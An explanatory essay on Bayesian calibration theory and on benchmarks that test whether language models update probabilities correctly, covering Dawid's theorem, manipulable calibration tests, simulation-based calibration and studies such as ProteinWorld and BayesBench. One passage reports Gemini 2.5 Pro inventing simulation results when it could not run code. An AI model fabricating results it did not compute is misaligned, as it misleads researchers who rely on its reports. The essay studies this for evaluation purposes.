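There is a genuine connection between Bayes' rule and calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a Bayesian who forecasts one event after another is certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem has five premises:

1. The forecaster starts with a single coherent probability distribution over everything it might ever observe.
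2. Its information only grows, so it never forgets anything.
3. It learns the outcome of each event before it forecasts the next.
4. Each forecast is the probability of the next event, conditional on everything the forecaster knows by then.
5. Whoever checks the forecasts decides which days to include before knowing what happened on them. "All days with a forecast near 30%" and "all days after a rainy day" are allowed, but "all dry days" is not.

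Under these premises, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that the difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happen shrinks to zero as the number of selected days grows. For example, if the checker selects the days with a forecast near 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them.

In the proof, each day's error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knows beforehand, the forecast is the expected value of the outcome, so the expected error is zero, as in a fair bet. The variance of each error is at most 1/4. Dawid divides the error on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so the sum converges to a finite value. By a standard lemma, the average error then goes to zero.

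The theorem fails without the premise that the forecaster learns the outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of events whose order makes no difference to it only if it regards them as independent. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to the clinic's base rate being 10% or 50%. It gives every visitor a 30% chance, which by its own assumptions must be either 20 points too high or 20 points too low. If it learned the outcomes, it could soon tell which. A language model that answers each benchmark question in a separate conversation gets no feedback either, so the theorem does not apply to it.

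### Why this gives outsiders no guarantee

The forecaster's certainty comes from its own prior, which may be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and therefore certain of being calibrated, but would probably be wrong within days. The high-prior program is in the same position if it treats the 60% as settled. It will give 86% to the next person with a positive test, however many healthy people it has already rated at 86%. Dawid writes that such a forecaster "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

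The guarantee also holds in the real world if the prior does not rule out the truth. A program that starts by treating all base rates as equally plausible would estimate the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing that k of n visitors are ill. After 300 cases among 1,000 visitors, it would estimate a rate of 30.0% and give a visitor who tests positive a 63% chance of being ill. But this program assumes that visitors are independent. If ill people arrive in clusters during an outbreak, its forecasts will be right on average but too low just after an ill visitor.

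*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that every coherent forecaster, whatever its prior, is miscalibrated on some process, such as weather that depends on the forecast and always makes it wrong. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) proves that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences, in the topological sense of the word. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days. Whatever the first player adds, the second can follow it with a run of days that contradict the forecasts, long enough to pull the frequency of snow away from the average forecast again.

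A Bayesian's own prior gives all these sequences together a probability of zero, so "typical" in this sense does not mean probable. Belot sees no special problem for practical statisticians, but the result counts against the idea that rationality requires people to be certain that they are well calibrated.

Observed miscalibration is still evidence against the forecaster's assumptions. The high-prior program's probabilities imply that about 326 of the 380 people with positive tests should be ill, with a standard deviation of 7. The actual number is 240, more than twelve standard deviations lower. Dawid compares such miscalibration to a failed significance test and concludes that it must cast doubt on the forecaster's whole distribution, but he gives no precise rule for when to abandon that distribution.

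The failure does not show which assumption is wrong. A program with the correct prior of 30% would also output 86% if it used a likelihood ratio of 14 instead of 4 for a positive test, and an arithmetic error might produce the same result. Researchers can narrow down the cause by drawing the test cases from the program's own prior and likelihoods, which makes both correct by construction. Miscalibration then indicates an error in computing the posterior, which is the idea behind simulation-based calibration.

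Reading every 86% as 63% would fix the calibration. According to Dawid, a coherent forecaster cannot make this correction, because it already used the past outcomes to arrive at 86%. Making the correction would mean admitting that its original distribution was wrong. Users of a statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, don't face this dilemma, because they trust the system only provisionally and can modify or replace it.

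### Calibration without any knowledge

A forecaster can also become calibrated without knowing anything about what it forecasts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster's method is deterministic, Nature can keep it miscalibrated by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature picks.

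Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method for doing this. Suppose a program uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast, it tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number that would match it exactly. Say it has forecast 60% on 20 days, of which 14 were rainy instead of 12, so the gap is +2. It has also forecast 70% on 20 days, of which 10 were rainy instead of 14, so the gap is −4.

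The program now says 60% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3, which makes the smaller gap proportionally more likely to be chosen. If it rains, a forecast of 60% widens its gap and a forecast of 70% narrows its own. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. To see that the two effects nearly cancel, let a be 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and average the product of the old gap and the new error:

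2/3 × 2 × (a − 0.6) + 1/3 × (−4) × (a − 0.7) = 0.13

The result does not depend on the weather, a. The small remainder comes from the distance between 60% and 70%, and it shrinks if the program uses finer steps. If some forecast has a gap of exactly zero, the program uses that forecast. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbours always exists, because the gap is never negative at 0% and never positive at 100%, so its sign must change somewhere in between. A slightly different version guarantees a long-run calibration error of at most half a step, or 5 percentage points here.

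The method's only information about the weather is the program's own record. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it corrects past errors and predicts nothing. It works as long as the weather being forecast does not depend on the outcome of the random choice. They add that because calibration is so easy to achieve, it is not surprising that superforecasters and election forecasters are well calibrated, though they do not claim that these people hedge in this way.

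A language model can't use the method on a benchmark that gives no feedback. But in a forecasting tournament with regular rounds, a developer could get a similar effect by adjusting a system's forecasts after each round.

### Other tests that ignorant forecasters can pass

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a large class of tests, including stricter ones, has the same weakness. Suppose that a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows only how the test works can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Vohra (2011) survey this result and later work in *Calibration*.

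The proof again uses a game against Nature. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate the true probabilities from it and pass the test. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that a player who may randomise does no worse by committing first. So some randomised forecasting method passes the test against every strategy Nature could choose.

Checking calibration on more selections of days does not help either. For any list of selection rules, even one containing every rule a computer could carry out, an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated on all of them in the long run.

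Later work found several ways out:

- **Hypothetical forecasts.** Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that a test can exclude ignorant forecasters only if it uses predictions that depend on data nobody has observed yet. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test. The forecaster has to submit a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history.
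- **Assumptions about the process.** If the order of the outcomes carries no information, a suitable test needs only the actual forecasts, according to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013).
- **Limited computing power.** Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, a task for which no efficient conventional method is known.
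- **A rival forecaster.** *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test that compares how probable two forecasters' predictions made the actual outcomes. If one of them knows the true process, the test either identifies that forecaster or the other one's forecasts are close to the truth. If neither knows it, both may still be able to fool a comparative test.

These theorems show that a good calibration record is weak evidence of knowledge when the forecaster gets feedback. They are about the worst case, and none of them shows that any AI system games its tests. Getting hypothetical forecasts is also more practical with AI systems than with people, because researchers can run a program on any history, while no human expert could write down a forecast for every possible one.

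### What proper scores and subgroups add

Proper scores reward information as well as calibration, so the correct-prior program gets a much better Brier score (0.143) than the base-rate program (0.210). But we know that 0.143 is the best possible score only because the example specifies how often the test is wrong. For real questions, nobody knows the best possible score, so a proper score can show which of two forecasters did better but not whether either used its evidence correctly.

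The ranking of calibrated forecasters by how informative their forecasts are can also depend on the score. In one example from *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under a different proper score. By contrast, Foster and Hart prove that a method guaranteed to be calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper score.

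A program can also get an excellent score without using Bayes' rule. Foster and Hart discuss a procedure that replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecast was the same. Applied to the high-prior program, it would turn 86% into about 63% and 27% into about 10%, and the Brier score would approach 0.143. A program that updated backwards, giving 10% after a positive test and 63% after a negative one, would end up with the same corrected forecasts and the same score. The procedure works as long as the program gives different forecasts after different results.

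Requiring calibration within subgroups exposes the base-rate program, which gives 30% whatever the test result. This works for any evidence the researchers list, but a short list can omit relevant evidence. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever. A program that always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, although it always rains after two dry days.

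Testing calibration on every combination of findings takes a lot of data when there are many findings. Ten yes-or-no findings about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so at about 256 cases per combination, a test would need roughly 260,000 patients. Even a program that passed could have gotten its probabilities by counting outcomes in old records, without combining a prior with a likelihood.

### Paired questions

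Researchers could test updating more directly by asking about the same case several times and changing only the evidence. They could ask each clinic program about a visitor with no test result, then with a positive result, and then with a negative one, using a separate conversation each time. Dividing the odds after the evidence by the odds before it gives the factor that the program applied. This factor is always 1 for the base-rate program. For the other two programs, it is 4 after a positive test and 1/4 after a negative one, so the high-prior program passes despite its poor calibration. The test therefore does not check whether the prior is right, and a program that had memorised the answers would also pass.

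Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used this design with up to 240 short descriptions of scenes. Each came with a hypothesis, a sentence that made it more likely and a sentence that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if a water-splashing festival is nearby. The study tested 15 combinations of model and settings, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen. In all 15, the stated probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points.

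When the prompt introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned, the movement was clearly smaller in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 2 to 9 points. Some discounting of hearsay is reasonable, but the data can't show how much discounting is reasonable, because the people who labelled the sentences judged only their direction. For the same reason, Jhang makes no claim about whether the models updated too much or too little.

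Researchers have to know the likelihoods to check the size of an update. *Resist and Update* (2026) specifies them in a test of how models respond when a user disagrees. A hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the model receives signals with stated likelihood ratios. The same disagreement appears in at least nine versions. In some, it comes from a user of stated reliability and counts as evidence. In others, it is only pressure or a claim to prestige. If the user is right 80% of the time, the disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 4, while a user who is right half the time provides no evidence. A model that always gives in and a model that never does will both fail some versions.

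Two observers who give the same probability may need to update it differently on the same evidence. Suppose one has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and the other has seen 20 heads in 40, and both started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first should say 60% and the second 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give past evidence its proper weight. They showed nine open models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved, to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. The correct figure is 64 in both cases. The models' figures ranged from 20 to 53 for the full record and from 9 to 151 for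 the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the counts were written out in a reasoning step before the answer, the figures were between 58 and 67 for both forms, but the answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

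## Comparing a model's updates with a known correct answer

Researchers can test updating most directly with a task in which they choose the prior and the likelihoods themselves. They can then calculate the correct posterior, called the reference posterior, after each piece of evidence and compare it with the model's answer. In the clinic example, the reference posterior after a positive test is 63%. An answer of 80% is 17 percentage points too high, whether or not the patient is ill.

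A simple difference is enough when there are only two possibilities. With more, researchers need a distance between two whole distributions, and they usually choose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(h) × ln[P(h) / Q(h)]

The sum runs over all hypotheses h, P is the reference posterior and Q is the model's answer. The result is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the extra log loss that the model can expect compared with a forecaster who reports the reference posterior. After a positive test in the clinic, it takes these values:

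| Model's answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 63% (correct) | 0 |
| 80% (the test's detection rate) | 0.08 |
| 30% (no update) | 0.23 |
| 100% | infinite |

Filbry and colleagues avoid infinite divergences by raising any probability below one in a million to that figure and rescaling the rest. An answer of 100% then has a divergence of 4.4, which is still far worse than making no update.

Swapping P and Q gives a different measure, which mainly penalises a model for keeping hypotheses that the evidence has ruled out. Filbry and colleagues chose the version above because they consider it worse for a scientist to discard a hypothesis too early than to keep one too long. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood, so a hypothesis at zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence.

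### Guessing what a traveller wants

Qiu and colleagues designed their flight task so that a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights with different departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the simulated customer chose. For each of the four features, a customer has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The study excludes the one with no preference on any feature, which leaves 624 customers.

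The exact program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving every customer type a probability of 1/624 and updates these probabilities after each choice. The researchers measured progress by asking for recommendations on 100 new sets of flights after each round, without telling the assistant which were right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
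|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

Five of the eight models gained 3 points or less from four more rounds of evidence. Qiu and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they prompted models to reason step by step, described the flights only in numbers or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. All eight models are old, and none had a reasoning mode like those of current models. The human participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the customers, also fell far short of the exact program.

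The gain in accuracy between rounds is a better measure of updating than the final accuracy, which can be high simply because the model started with a good prior. In another experiment, 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights. The untrained models predicted these choices well after a single round but did not improve afterwards. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, write that untrained models typically take the shortcut of assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

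Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models in two ways. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight that the customer would choose. The other learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The researchers tested both versions on flights, on hotels and on a shopping task with real products. The table shows the average final accuracy of the three models:

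| Task | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Shopping | 52% | 63% | 71% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. The right answer in the first round depends on preferences that no assistant could know yet, so a model that imitates it learns to give answers with no basis in the conversation. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far. Qiu and colleagues had expected training on these guesses to teach models to stay uncertain and revise their beliefs. Consistent with this, the Gemma model trained on them responded more strongly to informative choices. For example, if two flights differ only in price, the customer's choice directly reveals a preference about price.

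The shopping result matters most for practical use, because customers' wishes are too varied for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program for them. Training on flights still helped with shopping, though less than training on shopping itself.

These experiments mostly measure choices, and two assistants can recommend the same flight while holding very different probabilities. The choices also don't show whether the trained models compute posteriors internally. Qiu and colleagues came closer to measuring the models' beliefs by asking the models to rate the customer's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5. A program that used these ratings to work out the best flight was generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations, so the recommendations apparently didn't use all the information the models had about the customer.

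### Inferring a cause and predicting from it

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) directly tested this gap between inference and use in seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. In one task, a model sees 50 film ratings by a viewer who belongs to one of four types. After each rating, it has to say which type the viewer is and how many stars the viewer would give another film. The prompts use labels such as "Item 14" instead of film titles, so knowledge of cinema does not help.

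The reference posterior for the type comes from Bayes' rule. The correct prediction for the new film is then a weighted average over the types:

P(stars) = Σ P(type | ratings so far) × P(stars | type)

Samanta and colleagues used total variation to measure distances from these two distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. On their scale, 0 means two distributions are identical and 100 means they do not overlap.

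| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for predicted stars |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models inferred the type better, but their predictions were further from the correct ones. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use what they infer about a hidden quantity to make good predictions. Some models predicted the average rating a little better when the prompt stated the type that the model itself considered most likely.

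Part of the distance is unavoidable because the prompts gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the reference used the full distribution of ratings. Every model had this same handicap, so it does not explain why the larger ones did worse.

A likelier explanation is how the researchers measured the models' beliefs. They asked for a single letter and treated the token probabilities of the letters as credences. Suppose a model correctly believes that four stars is the most likely rating, with a probability of 40%. If it gives its best answer as instructed, it may put nearly all its token probability on four stars, which is a distance of about 60 from the correct distribution. The measured error would be smaller for the viewer's type, because the correct posterior itself concentrates on one type as the ratings accumulate. If larger models were only better at picking the best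 answer, the table would look much the same. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the measured distributions can vary with the format of the question.

The same doubt applies to their coin task. A model is given the results of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the reference starts with every bias equally likely. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%, which the researchers call over-updating. But the researchers prompted the models to predict the next toss with one letter. The best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a probability near 100% may reflect that guess rather than over-updating.

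The number of coin tosses in each message also changed the results. The smallest Qwen model's average error was 26 percentage points with one toss per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all 100 in one message. The order and number of heads did not cause these differences, so the error is partly due to the format of the conversation.

### Invented proteins and familiar animals

Filbry and colleagues designed their protein task, ProteinWorld, so that a model could not answer from memory. For each test, a program creates a new world with random numerical properties, and a language model invents names for the proteins, their attributes and the experiments. Each problem is new, so no training text can contain its answer. The invented names also keep the tested model from using knowledge about real proteins, which would give it a different prior from the one in the prompt. The model can still use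 methods it learned from textbooks, since the task is meant to test that skill.

One small example has four equally likely proteins. An experiment called ProtFold-X Analysis measures a property called the Helix-Torsion Index and returns −1.47. The prompt says that the index follows a bell curve for each protein and gives the curve's mean and variance. The likelihood is the height of the curve at −1.47, which is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Since the priors are equal, they cancel:

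P(Xylocorein | −1.47) = 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967

The correct probabilities were 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave these values with reasoning mode on, but with it off gave 0.643 and 0.357, a KL divergence of 0.32 from the correct answer. Filbry and colleagues describe the answer without reasoning as typical of the stronger models in that mode. Those models often named the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker models did hardly better than chance.

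The main experiment used eight proteins with eight attributes each. The researchers generated five worlds and made each protein the correct answer once in each world, giving 40 runs of six experiments. They compared each model with two exact Bayesian programs. The first received the same experimental results as the model and supplied the reference posterior. The second chose its own experiments, which showed how much the model's errors worsened its final results. Betting tests had already suggested that the stronger models' probabilities are mostly coherent within one conversation, so the researchers treated the probabilities the models stated as a posterior.

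Reasoning mode kept the KL divergence close to zero over all six experiments. Gemma 4 31B also eventually assigned as much probability to the true protein as the second program did. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model reached its output limit before the final division.

Every model that the researchers inspected kept rechecking its answer for thousands of tokens after getting it right. An automated laboratory that updates its beliefs after each experiment would use these extra tokens every time.

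The second task is Twenty Questions, in which a model has to identify one of 40 animals. Nobody can write down the true likelihoods, such as the probability of "yes" to "Does it swim?" for a capybara, so Filbry and colleagues took them from the model. They asked it for the likelihoods separately for each animal and question, then multiplied them to get the reference posterior. They compared this with the model's judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. The test measures only whether the model's judgements agree with each other, so a model that wrongly treats capybaras as unable to swim can still get a perfect score.

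When the models did not use reasoning, their two sets of judgements diverged after a few questions. Reasoning reduced the gap in all three models that had a reasoning mode, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in ProteinWorld. The researchers used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it, so some of the improvement may come from the change in how probabilities were measured. The list of candidate animals also grew during the game, which strict Bayesian updating does not allow.

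### What running code adds

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other through squares and other nonlinear functions. The likelihood of a result is then an average over all the attribute values a protein might have, and no formula gives this average. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws many random examples of each protein, calculates the probability of the observed result for each example, and averages these probabilities.

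Filbry and colleagues describe one case in detail. After two experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these posteriors under three conditions:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

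The second column of model answers shows what the model answered when told to reason about the distributions instead of simulating. This instruction was meant to stop it from making up simulation results, as it had done when it could not run code. The model noticed that one result pointed to a positive value of a certain attribute, and it ruled out two of the proteins because their values are negative on average. But individual proteins vary around that average, and the two still had a combined probability of 42%.

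The answer in this column has a KL divergence of about 4.9, which is worse than the 1.1 for the answer based on an imaginary simulation. But only the answer in this column puts Chronocortin first, as the reference does, so a researcher who wanted only the most likely protein would prefer it.

When the model uses code, the divergence is about 0.001. The program it wrote drew a million samples per protein and the researchers' reference drew 30,000, so random sampling error in the two simulations can account for the remaining difference. In the full set of runs, the model with code also matched the Bayesian program's final results.

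Only one model, from 2025, took this test with code. Not every model invents simulation results when it can't run code. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run a program and tried to approximate the answer by hand.

These results bear on how developers build automated researchers. Some systems use a language model only to estimate individual likelihoods, which ordinary software then combines into a posterior. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt one such system for Twenty Questions and compared it with a single prompt that left all the updating to the model. Three recent reasoning models identified the animals about as often with the single prompt as with the rebuilt system.

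### Checking networks that output posteriors

Networks trained only to output posteriors often serve in fields such as astronomy, where the correct posterior is too hard to compute. Their developers can still simulate cases and see whether the network's answers fit the parameters behind them. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this into a standard procedure:

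1. Draw a parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data with that parameter.
3. Give the data to the network and draw, for example, 99 samples from the posterior it outputs.
4. Count how many samples are smaller than the true parameter. This count, the rank, lies between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and check that every rank is about equally common.

The ranks should be uniform because, for given data, the true parameter is a random draw from the correct posterior. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains this with a guessing game. If the network is perfect and someone mixes the true value in with the 99 samples, nobody can pick it out better than by chance, so it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

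The distribution of ranks shows how the network's posteriors are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, so very low and very high ranks are too common. If they are too wide, middle ranks are too common. If they are systematically too low, high ranks are too common. Talts and colleagues point out that a single simulation cannot reveal these errors, because a correct posterior sometimes misses the true value and one that is far too wide usually includes it.

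*Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) is a typical example. The researchers simulated catalogues of galaxy clusters, used a neural network to infer the cosmological parameters from them, and found the network well calibrated, with a barely noticeable tendency to overconfidence. The procedure takes thousands of repetitions, which suits such networks because they produce a posterior quickly once trained. A language model that writes out its reasoning would take far longer.

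A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the rank test, like the base-rate program in a calibration test. The ranks are uniform because the true parameter and all the samples come from the prior. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, adds that errors can cancel out, for example if a network's estimates are too high for some data and too low for others.

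*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that the first problem, which many statisticians had considered unavoidable, disappears if researchers rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameter. The most useful choice is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given a parameter value. Researchers calculate it for the true parameter and for each sample, then rank the results. The true parameter produced the data, so it usually fits them better than random draws from the prior do.

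The clinic shows how this works. Call a patient's state a fit if it agrees with the test result, which means ill with a positive test or healthy with a negative one:

| Source of the patient's state | Share ill | Share that fit the test result |
|---|---|---|
| The actual patients | 30% | 80% |
| Draws from the correct posterior | 30% | 80% |
| Draws from the base-rate program | 30% | 55% |

The program that always outputs 30% gets the share of ill patients right, so the share of fits can reveal its error but a check on the patient's state alone cannot. Because there are only two possible states, many draws tie with the true one. Modrák and colleagues handle this by placing the true value at random among its ties.

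In simulations by Modrák and colleagues with three data points, checking the likelihood took only a handful of repetitions to expose a program that returned the prior, and about 20 to expose one that ignored a single data point. When a program ignored one of 20 data points, the overall likelihood had barely revealed the problem after 1,000 repetitions, although the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed it fairly quickly. Modrák and colleagues also prove that, in principle, the method can detect any wrong posterior if it checks the right quantity. However, the quantity they construct is of no practical use because it requires the correct posterior.

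Many simulators can produce data but can't calculate the likelihood of that data. In these cases, researchers can sort the simulated cases by some feature of the data and check the ranks of the true values in each group. If a network returns the prior, the true values will rank mostly high in one group and mostly low in another. This check needs more simulations because each group contains only some of them.

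### Questions without an agreed likelihood

The main objection to all these tests is that real questions rarely come with a prior and a likelihood. If a drug fails in a small trial, one expert may think this result is twice as likely for a useless drug as for a useful one, and another may think it is ten times as likely. Both can apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach different posteriors, so there is no single reference answer to compare with the model's.

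*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models real scientific evidence in up to 16 pieces and measured how far their log-odds moved towards the true outcome. It reports the movement in decibans, where a tenfold change in the odds is 10 and the clinic's positive test is 6. Qwen3 without reasoning moved the most, by 4.4 decibans (multiplying the odds by 2.7), and Claude Opus 5 moved the least, by 1.4 decibans (a factor of 1.4). The researchers note that a large movement may be a good response to strong evidence or an indiscriminate overreaction.

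A reference posterior can also be exact and still describe the world badly. The Bayesian Assistant in the flight task assumes that customers choose according to their preferences, but the 500 human customers sometimes chose against the preferences they had stated. Models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant predicted these customers' choices better than it did. A comparison with the reference posterior would still have counted the models' departures from it as errors.

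Simulation-based calibration shares this limit, because the test cases come from the same simulator as the training data. For real data, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) recommends posterior predictive checks. Researchers draw parameters from the network's posterior, simulate new data with them and see whether the real data look typical of the simulated data. A failure means the network or the simulator is wrong, but the check does not show which.

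Sometimes researchers can't calculate the correct answer but know one property it must have. In another part of BayesBench, models estimated the probability that the writer of a Reddit post about a personal conflict was at fault. Each model received the same facts either passively or in conversation with a simulated writer, so its estimate should have been the same in both cases. In conversation, the models gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault. The difference was greatest early on, and it shrank in the larger models as more facts emerged. This comparison shows a bias without a reference posterior, but it can't show what probability the facts warranted.

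Artificial tasks remain useful because they separate the steps of an update. A model that cannot combine a prior and likelihoods given in its prompt is unlikely to do better when it must also estimate them. If the model succeeds once it can run code, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, its earlier errors came from the calculation rather than the setup of the problem. On a real question, a wrong posterior could come from the setup or the calculation.

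Success on ProteinWorld proves less, because the prompt already states how much each piece of evidence should count, which is the hardest part to work out. On the "Gulf of America" question, Murphy's forecasting system had to estimate how much a presidential order and a new map label should count, and ProteinWorld doesn't test that skill. The shopping experiment by Qiu and colleagues is the best evidence that skills learned with exact posteriors carry over to less artificial problems. But it measured how often the models recommended the right product, so it doesn't show that their probabilities were correct.

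## Checking updates for consistency when the correct answer is unknown

Even without a reference posterior, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a visitor to a clinic a 30% chance of having a condition and estimates that 80% of people with the condition and 20% of people without it test positive. After a positive test, it gives the visitor a 45% chance of having the condition. By Bayes' rule, the first three figures imply a probability of about 63%, so the four cannot all be right.

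### A model's posterior against its own prior and likelihoods

The simplest check is to ask for the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations, so that the model can't work out one from the others. With many possible hypotheses, it is easier to compare two at a time. Bayes' rule then requires that

log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) = log(likelihood ratio)

The left side is the update the model made, and the right side is the update its own likelihoods call for.

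Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured both sides of Bayes' rule with token probabilities. In one example, a text about literature continues with "My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the priors. To get the posteriors, they insert "I prefer reading social observers." before that phrase and record the two probabilities again. To get the likelihoods, they name the favourite author first and record the probability of "social observers". They repeated this for 6,460 combinations, each with a pair of options, a piece of evidence and an opening text, in ten categories.

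Their measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), is the correlation between the two sides of the equation:

BCC = Corr(expected updates, observed updates)

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if the two kinds of update have no linear relationship. The researchers also report the gradient of the fitted line, which is 1 for a system that follows Bayes' rule. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families:

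| Family | Weights (billions) | BCC | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, apart from one pair of GPT-2 models. But even the best models updated their beliefs less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied, and in about a quarter of cases they updated in the wrong direction.

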